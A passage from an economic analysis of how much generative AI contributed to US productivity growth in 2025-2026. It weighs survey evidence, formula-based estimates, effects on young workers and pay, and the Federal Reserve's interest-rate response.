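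The newest wave of the survey, from early 2026, implies a larger gain. In it, 43% of US workers used generative AI, and users saved about 6% of their hours. If all of them used it every week, that would save 2.6% of all hours. But in 2024, 28% of workers used it at all and only 22% used it in a given week. If the proportion was the same in 2026, about 34% used it each week, saving 2.0% of all hours. Converting hours to output as before gives a total productivity gain of 1.6% to 2.0%.

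This comes to about half a percentage point a year over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's release. That is large compared with the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth since the last business cycle, so workers' reports are consistent with AI having a meaningful national effect. But the half-point figure is an upper estimate, because it assumes that workers spend all the time they save working. The gain's growth between the two survey waves is less certain, because the researchers later revised the 2024 results after changing the order of the questions.

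### What executives report

Executives report much smaller gains. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. That figure comes from the revised version of the paper; the first version put it at "over 80%". According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, when AI should already have been raising productivity by Brynjolfsson's account.

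The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. Brynjolfsson's article put productivity growth in 2025 at 1.3 points above the old average. If AI had caused even half of that difference, it would have added more in 2025 than these executives expected it to add in an average year.

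Part of the explanation is that "using AI" can mean very little. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their average was only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that some firms use AI for no more than three tasks. They also found that workers may use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, and that some firms adopt it without their workers using it. An executive could easily be unaware that workers are using AI the firm hasn't adopted, or overestimate how much they use AI it has adopted.

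In late 2024, even the heaviest users relied on AI for only a small part of their work. People in computing and mathematical jobs used it in nearly 12% of their working hours and said it saved them 2.5% of their time. The assisted work would have taken about a fifth longer without AI, which is a substantial gain. People in personal service jobs used AI in 1.3% of their hours and saved 0.4% of their time.

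Gains this small are also hard for an executive to notice. Suppose AI saves a company 2% of its hours over three years and the staff use half of that time for more work. Output per hour rises by about 1% over the three years, while changes in demand and prices can move revenue per employee by several percent in one year. An executive could honestly report no effect, even though a 1% gain at every company would show up in the national figures as about a third of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms but weak evidence against small ones.

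The average could also reflect large gains at a few firms, like the "power users" Brynjolfsson described. If one in ten equally sized firms raised its productivity by 10% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 1%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found substantial differences between companies in the Atlanta Fed's survey of nearly 750 executives. Some companies report gains, but this doesn't establish that enough of them do to noticeably raise the national total.

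Executives are far more enthusiastic when they talk to investors. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used a language model to classify about 911,000 sentences on productivity from 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results. The share of these sentences that also mentioned AI rose from almost none before ChatGPT to about 15% by the end of 2025. Of the sentences that mentioned AI, 95% described productivity as rising, but about 95% also concerned the future.

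Executives mostly talk about the future when they discuss productivity. About a quarter of their sentences on productivity that didn't mention AI concerned the past or present, compared with a twentieth of those that did. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If many large companies had moved from investing in AI to profiting from it, the share of AI sentences about gains already made should have risen, because the companies would have had good reason to tell their shareholders.

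### How reliable are these reports?

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to speed them up considerably, but it slowed them down. Waiting for an AI tool and correcting its output can feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer, which may explain their mistake. Nobody knows whether office workers make the same mistake, but if they do, the estimates from worker surveys are too high.

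Self-reports can also change faster than the work itself. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that period, so they probably didn't become that much less useful. Developers may have grown more realistic, or the second survey may have reached less enthusiastic users. InfoQ also reports that engineering leaders spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output, so some of the time developers saved apparently became work for their managers.

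Interviews can show how companies get past these problems, but not how many succeed. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed only customers, so its sample probably overrepresents satisfied companies. But the finding fits the evidence on programmers, whose employers gain little from faster coding until they change how they review, test and publish the code. It also fits the J-curve, since redesigning that work takes time.

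Chen and Stratton's measure could test whether this is happening. If companies are clearing their bottlenecks, the number of finished projects should start to catch up with the amount of code, narrowing the gap between the 30% and the barely detectable increase in output. Their data end in March 2026, when many companies were still changing how they reviewed code.

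## How much could AI be adding, by calculation?

The use of AI probably added 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to US productivity growth in 2025, based on estimates of how much work people do with it and how much faster that work goes. That is between a quarter and a half of the 0.7-point rise in growth since the last business cycle (from 1.5% to 2.2% a year), and at most a quarter of the 1.3 points that Brynjolfsson described. Economists disagree so much about the inputs to this calculation that their forecasts for the next decade differ by a factor of ten or more.

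### The formula

The method comes from a theorem published by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978. Suppose kneading accounts for 10% of a bakery's costs and a new machine makes it 20% cheaper. Total costs fall by 2%, so the bakery can make about 2% more bread with the same resources. Hulten's theorem applies this reasoning to a whole economy. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the share of economic activity affected times the average cost saving in that activity. The approximation works best for small changes and assumes competitive markets.

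Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Daron Acemoglu is an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, and his paper had circulated since 2024. The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share × profitable share × saving × labor share.

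- **Exposed share** is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up.
- **Profitable share** is the fraction of those tasks on which using AI will be worth the cost.
- **Saving** is the average cut in labor costs on the tasks where firms use AI.
- **Labor share** is the part of those tasks' value that goes to workers, since the saving applies only to labor.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the two sets of inputs side by side.

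| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The exposed share matters most. Raising only that input from 20% to 60% would triple Acemoglu's result to 2.0%. His 20% comes from a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could make them much faster. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require. They also cite another task-based study, which found 18.5% for advanced economies. The task-based figures are easier to defend, because a job can require abilities that AI has and still consist largely of tasks that AI can't do.

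Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the share of AI-exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision that used the costs of the time, and applying it to a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper over that decade. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, the recent rate suggested by one estimate, the share rises to about 50% within ten years.

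Acemoglu estimated the saving by averaging the results of two trials, one with customer support agents and one with professional writers. Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers became 56% more productive, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. He was probably right to exclude it, since later experiments at three companies found a gain of 26% for programmers.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on which studies supply the inputs. They separately estimated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matches the US computer boom and 1.3 if it matches electricity in Europe. Acemoglu lowered his estimate of the total gain to less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI than those in the trials.

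### Newer estimates

Some institutional forecasts are close to Acemoglu's. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the coming decade. Alexander Arnon of the University of Pennsylvania estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or roughly 0.15 percentage points a year (Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*).

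Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, arrived at a far larger number. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did work tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. Pay per task was fixed, apart from bonuses, and people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to a productivity gain of 175%, and calculated

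0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

A gain of 20% over a decade is about 1.8% a year. The calculation treats a 175% rise in productivity as a 175% cost saving, although costs can't fall by more than 100%. Gains this large should be measured in logarithms, which would lower the result. But Merali also used the gain after five years, while the total for the decade depends on the gain after ten, which would be larger. Correcting both problems gives about 18% over the decade, so they nearly cancel.

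Merali's result depends much more on a missing input, the profitable share, which the calculation omits on the grounds that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's pay. In effect, this assumes that people will use AI for every exposed task. Including Acemoglu's 23% lowers the corrected 18% to about 4%, and including Aghion and Bunel's 50% lowers it to about 8%.

The experiment also gives reasons to doubt that gains will be so large on all exposed tasks. AI raised base pay by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.18 on tasks that required several steps in other software, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants had only basic chatbots, so the AI agents of 2026 might do better. But the people using AI also limited the gains. On analysis and writing, the best models scored about 6 out of 7 working alone, while people using them scored about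 4.3, no better than people using weak models.

Anthropic made a similar estimate in late 2025 from 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which put the average time saving at about 80%. If the whole economy adopted such systems over ten years, labor productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points a year higher and TFP growth 1.1 points higher. The estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the results outside the chat. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later halved its estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails.

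Forecasters who don't rely on this formula also expect a moderate effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. If AI accounts for the whole difference, the groups expect it to add about half a percentage point to annual growth.

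### How much work people already do with AI

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful inputs for judging 2025. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published it in September. The paper sets out three scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities, in which TFP ends up 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% higher than it would have been without AI. All three start from the same estimate of how much people used AI in mid-2026.

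Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks by then, and that people used it 10% of the times they did those tasks. AI therefore played a part in 1.4% of all work. They put the gain at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which means output per hour on that work was 35% to 57% higher. With a labor share of 60%, the formula gives

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25%,

or 0.38% with the larger gain. This is the total effect on TFP since 2024, not a yearly rate. But it is already between a third and a little over half of what Acemoglu forecast for ten years, so his forecast looks too low unless the use of AI soon stops growing.

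These inputs are rough. The 14% comes from data on the use of Claude, and Korinek and colleagues consider it conservative because it leaves out tasks people rarely use AI for. The 10% is a judgment based on Census surveys of firms. About 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it on only a few tasks.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. If AI lets firms sell a service that nobody could offer before, output rises without any existing task becoming cheaper. The formula also leaves out gains from reorganizing work. Electricity helped factories most when they changed their layouts, and a trial that measured only the cost of powering each machine would have missed that gain.

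Faster research could matter more in the long run. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be too low because AI could also help produce ideas, which would raise growth permanently. Korinek and colleagues include this effect and find that it adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. The effect is that small because research still requires physical experiments and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

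Economists disagree about how much AI could raise growth by speeding up research, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci describe in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Some expect the steps that AI can't speed up to limit growth, while others find that explosive growth is possible anyway if automation advances fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues add that AI helps a company make bold discoveries but also helps rivals replace them sooner, which can push companies toward safer, smaller improvements. Whichever view is right, research that AI sped up in 2025 could hardly have raised productivity in the same year.

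Other omissions make the formula's results too high. If AI could do a fifth of all work but people still had to do the other tasks in the same proportions, output per hour could rise by no more than 25%, however good AI became. Such bottlenecks have little effect while AI does a small part of all work. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does 30% of it, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%.

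Bottlenecks inside a single job are a more immediate problem. Programmers on GitHub turned only a fraction of their extra code into extra releases, so a forecast that measured AI's savings by the increase in code would badly overstate the productivity gain. Aghion and Bunel also warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs, which could keep out innovative new firms.

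### Why AI's gains have to keep growing

A single saving raises the level of productivity permanently, but it raises growth only while it is spreading. Suppose AI makes 3% of a country's work 35% more productive during 2025. Output per hour ends the year about 0.9% higher. If people use the same AI for the same work in 2026, output per hour stays 0.9% higher, but AI adds nothing to that year's growth. Its contribution in any year is approximately

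gain × increase in the share of work done with AI + share of work × increase in the gain.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until nearly everyone had one, with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. The formula treats AI like the light bulb, and Aghion and Bunel accept this for the gains they calculate, which they expect to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

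Better models can also keep growth up, but only if people use them widely. If newer models cut task times by 8% a year, as in Merali's experiment, and AI is used in 1.4% of all work, the improvement adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. If AI were used in 12% of all work, as in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, the same improvement would add about one percentage point.

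### What AI would have needed to do in 2025

The pickup is in labor productivity, while the formula gives TFP. If firms add equipment in step with their output, labor productivity rises by the TFP gain divided by the labor share. The labor share cancels out, so labor productivity rises by the share of work done with AI times the gain on that work. With a gain of 0.30, the share of work done with AI would have had to rise by about 1.2 percentage points (0.35 ÷ 0.30) in one year for AI to supply half of the 0.7-point pickup.

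| AI's part of the pickup | Points needed | Extra share of all work, if AI adds 35% | Extra share of all work, if AI adds 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Half of 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| All of 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| A quarter of 1.3 | 0.33 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Half of 1.3 | 0.65 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
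| All of 1.3 | 1.30 | 4.3 points | 2.9 points |

By mid-2026, AI played a part in about 1.4% of all work. If half of that use began in 2025, slightly more than an even pace would give, AI added 0.2 to 0.3 points to productivity growth that year. It is therefore quite plausible that AI accounts for a quarter of the 0.7-point pickup. It could account for half, but only if most of the AI use measured by mid-2026 began in 2025. For AI to account for all of it, use on the 14% of tasks that AI affected would have had to rise by 11 to 17 percentage points during 2025, but it had reached only 10% by mid-2026.

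Brynjolfsson's larger figure of 1.3 points is harder to explain by AI. AI could have supplied a quarter of it only if the gains were near the top of the range. For AI to have supplied all of it, AI use would have had to grow in 2025 alone by two to three times the total use measured by mid-2026. Assuming that AI can do more tasks doesn't change this, because the calculation includes only the work people actually do with AI.

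AI could have raised output per hour by more than this if it mostly replaced workers instead of helping them. When AI takes over a task completely, machines replace all the labor that went into it, and that labor is freed for other work. With their mid-2026 inputs, Korinek and colleagues' approximate equations give output per worker 0.6% to 1.3% higher than it would be without AI, or roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year. But to do this, firms would need a lot more equipment, and in the official data capital grew no faster in 2025 than in the two years before.

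Workers' reports of the time they save also suggest a larger contribution, about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year between late 2024 and early 2026. That would account for more than half of the pickup, and possibly all. But if people use only half of the saved time for work, AI's contribution falls to between 0.2 and 0.35 points, close to the estimate based on Korinek and colleagues' inputs.

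## What does faster productivity growth mean for jobs, pay and interest rates?

Faster productivity growth has not brought widespread job losses to the United States, but young people are finding it harder to enter occupations where AI can do much of the work. Pay has risen more slowly than output per hour, and workers' share of output has fallen to a record low. Interest rates have gone up, although the current chair of the Federal Reserve had argued that AI would help keep them low.

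### How productivity affects jobs

Brynjolfsson took strong output growth and few new jobs as a sign of productivity growth. The arithmetic is right, but slower productivity growth would not necessarily have created more jobs, since output would probably have grown more slowly too.

Suppose a bakery's staff learn to bake 10% more loaves an hour. If wages are the only cost and the owner passes on the whole saving, the price of a loaf falls by about 9%. The effect on jobs depends on how much more bread customers buy at the lower price. If they buy 21% more, the bakery needs 10% more hours of work. If they buy 10% more, it needs the same hours, and if they buy 5% more, it needs about 5% fewer.

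Most people already eat about as much bread as they want, so the last case is the most likely for a bakery. But customers then spend about 5% less on bread and can spend the money on other things, which people have to make. New technology also leads to new products and new kinds of work.

Employment could still fall for a while if jobs disappeared faster than people could move to new ones, and for longer if AI also did most of the new work. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described three possible paths. Businesses might adopt AI gradually, with some retraining and little lasting unemployment. AI might improve so fast that it causes a "jobless boom". Or progress might stall and leave investors with losses. Barr thought the research so far fitted gradual adoption best. He cited a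 New York Fed survey in which far more firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off.

Julia Coronado, founder of the research firm Macropolicy Perspectives, told Gulf Times that companies used new technology to expand their workforces during the internet boom but are now more likely to use AI to shrink them.

In an August 2026 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson said managers could choose to use AI to raise employment and productivity together. He expects productivity to be growing faster by 2030, with unemployment within its historical range. He also complained that US tax policy favors capital over labor, which encourages firms to replace workers with machines.

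### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment for some workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

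Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the sample and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread displacement.

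The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was larger in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them than in those where they use it for help with their own work. Base pay hardly differed between occupations more and less exposed to AI, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The 16% that Brynjolfsson cited in his *Financial Times* article came from an earlier version of this study, which used a different method. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, and it has since widened by four percentage points.

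The size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the comparison. The table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Data | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 points |
| The same, adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates | −9 points |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | −13 points |
| Census Bureau survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points |

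The adjustment for education is hard to interpret because it removes part of AI's effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The Census result is a more serious problem, because it covers the whole country and is too small to distinguish from zero. The Census and ADP data agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found AI-exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few very small businesses.

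The comparison is also complicated by an earlier swing, which shows that employment in these occupations can diverge sharply without generative AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. A return to normal can't explain the other 17 or so, which came after ChatGPT's release and took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level.

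Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in the earlier version flawed. Another possible cause is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, but the gap stayed at 18 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of young people, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not reproduce that result in the ADP data.

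On the other side, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the study, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs could explain only part of the rise in productivity growth. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If employment of young workers in those groups had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have been at most 1.2% higher. Producing the same output without those workers would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The true figure is probably much lower, because the ADP sample has more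 exposed jobs than the economy as a whole.

### Few new jobs, but few new workers

Job growth can be weak even if AI isn't replacing people. Barr said that job creation had been near zero in 2025, but so had growth in the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Lower immigration was one reason. With few additional people looking for work, total employment can't grow much, however many workers employers want.

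The US labor force is about 170 million people. If it grows by 1% a year, employers need to add nearly 140,000 jobs a month to keep the unemployment rate steady, but if it grows by 0.3%, about 40,000 are enough. Payrolls grew by an average of 63,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters. That would be too few jobs with labor force growth of 1%, but enough with growth of 0.3%.

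The unemployment rate was about 4.1% in September 2026, and Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said job gains had kept pace with the workforce. If AI had replaced workers on a large scale, unemployment would probably have risen, although the rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. Payrolls fell unexpectedly in November, but economists considered the drop temporary.

A slow labor market could also explain part of the young-worker gap, because slow hiring affects new graduates more than people who already have jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and are still looking for a first job when hiring slows. However, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, so this can't be the whole explanation.

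### Why pay has lagged behind productivity

Workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. This labor share was the lowest since the series began in 1947. In December the Bureau revised labor costs per unit of output down, which probably lowered the share further, to about 52.7% if estimates of business prices did not change.

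The labor share can fall while pay rises. Suppose a baker makes 10 loaves an hour that sell for $5 each, and earns $30 of the $50, or 60%. If she speeds up to 11 loaves and her pay rises by 5% to $31.50, her share of the $55 falls to about 57%. Her share would stay at 60% only if her pay rose by 10%, as much as her productivity.

Something similar has happened nationally. The figures below are from the November release, and real hourly pay includes benefits and allows for consumer prices.

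| Period | Productivity growth | Growth in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

From 2022 to 2025, productivity rose by 7.7% and real hourly pay by 3.7%. Part of this gap comes from differences in prices rather than a fall in the labor share. The labor share depends on the prices of what businesses sell, while real pay depends on the prices of what workers buy, including rent and imports. If the prices of what workers buy rise faster, real pay grows more slowly than productivity even when workers keep the same share of output.

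AI could lower the labor share. When a law firm replaces a junior lawyer's time with AI services, income moves from the lawyer to the owners of the servers and software. If businesses replaced 1% of all the labor they pay for with AI services that cost the same amount, the labor share would fall by about half a percentage point.

But the timing suggests other causes as well. The gap between productivity and real pay was widest in 2023, when few firms used AI, and the labor share was already falling in the 2000s. Barr said in February that there was little evidence of AI affecting wage growth or the distribution of income. In the ADP data, base pay has grown at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, which is consistent with his statement about wages.

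AI may have caused some of the fall in the US labor share without replacing any workers. High profits at companies that sell chips and computing power lower the share, whatever their customers do with AI. Servers also wear out quickly, and the official measure counts the income used to replace them as non-labor income. Tariffs have a similar effect, because the value of output includes the duties, which go to the government. Slow hiring also makes it harder for workers to get a raise by changing jobs.

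AI could also change how pay is distributed among workers. Barr pointed out that it could narrow differences in pay because inexperienced workers gain more from it, but could widen them because high earners use it more.

### The argument for lower interest rates

The Federal Reserve raises interest rates to slow spending when inflation is too high. Faster productivity growth could reduce the need for this by holding down unit labor costs, the cost of the labor in each unit of output:

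growth in unit labor costs ≈ growth in hourly pay − productivity growth.

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, unit labor costs rose by 1.8% and productivity by 2.4%, so hourly pay rose by about 4.2%. If productivity had grown at 1.5%, its average in the last business cycle, the same pay growth would have increased unit labor costs by 2.7%, giving businesses more reason to raise prices.

Alan Greenspan made this argument as Fed chair in the mid-1990s. Daly, who was then starting her career at the San Francisco Fed, recalls that under standard models the Fed should have raised rates, because unemployment was falling and inflation was a concern. Official productivity figures were weak, but Greenspan thought they were wrong because businesses were investing so heavily in computers. Reports from companies supported his view. Trucking firms, for example, were using GPS to avoid empty return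 trips. The Fed was patient, and the economy grew strongly without a surge in inflation. Daly acknowledges that deregulation, global trade and stable food and energy prices also helped.

Warsh applied similar reasoning to AI before he became chair in 2026. He wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* in late 2025 that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the search for a new chair, praised Greenspan's example and said the next chair should have an open mind about a productivity boom.

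Daly sees an important difference between today and the 1990s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. In the 1990s, Greenspan heard good reports from companies, but the national data were poor. Now productivity growth has appeared in the official data, but economists can't easily link it to AI, and companies tell Daly they haven't seen the gains yet. She called herself "bullish" but wanted more evidence that the gains would last.

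The argument also requires businesses to pass on their lower costs to customers. Consumer prices rose by about 3.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice as fast as unit labor costs. Productivity growth may have held inflation down, but not to the Fed's 2% target. If workers eventually win raises that match their productivity, unit labor costs will rise faster again.

### Why AI could push rates up first

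Companies have to build data centers before anyone can use them, so AI raises demand before it raises supply. Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed to higher prices for chips, software, electricity, water and construction labor, and to about $1.5 trillion of announced data center investment. Consumers pay some of these costs. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Cook expects AI to keep pushing prices up in the near term and productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years.

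Faster productivity growth can also raise interest rates permanently, through the neutral rate. This is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy that is close to full employment with stable inflation. If companies expect new technology to be profitable, they want to borrow more. If households expect higher incomes, they save less. Both push up the neutral rate. A standard textbook model expresses the households' side as

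neutral rate after inflation = impatience + *σ* × growth in consumption per person.

Impatience is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. If *σ* is 1 and consumption growth rises permanently by 0.7 percentage points, the amount productivity growth rose between the last two business cycles, the neutral rate also rises by 0.7 points. If the Fed left its own rate unchanged, it would then be stimulating the economy more than before. In practice the effect is uncertain because other things also affect the neutral rate, such as an aging population that saves more.

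In 2025, Barr modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. He concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson made the same point in November 2026, adding that rates could be higher over time even if inflation fell.

Both arguments could be right at different times. If businesses are already benefiting from AI, as Brynjolfsson believes, they can supply more now, which helps hold down prices. If most are still investing, demand is probably growing faster than AI's contribution to supply. The continued rise in AI spending makes Cook's concern more persuasive for now. Faster productivity growth helps contain labor costs whatever its cause, but the cause matters to the Fed because it affects how long the growth will last.

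### What the Fed has done

The Fed raised its target interest rate for overnight loans between banks by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September 2026, to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first rate change with Warsh as chair. The decision was unanimous and the first increase in three years, according to *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026). In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh described productivity growth as strong but inflation as too high, at about 3.6% on the Fed's preferred measure.

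On 28 October the Fed left rates unchanged, though Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point increase (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). On 8 December Reuters reported that economists and investors expected an increase to between 4% and 4.25% the next day, and that markets were leaning toward another in January.

Warsh's public comments on AI have become more mixed. *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in October he linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure. In November he said AI could speed up the discovery of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned of job losses and a fall in share prices if the investment disappoints, but did not mention inflation.

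He has set up a task force to study AI, productivity and jobs. In an August speech at Jackson Hole, published by the Federal Reserve, he said its recommendations would not affect current rate decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists the task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. All three work for organizations that develop or invest in AI, so the Fed will need to test their conclusions against the views of economists who don't.
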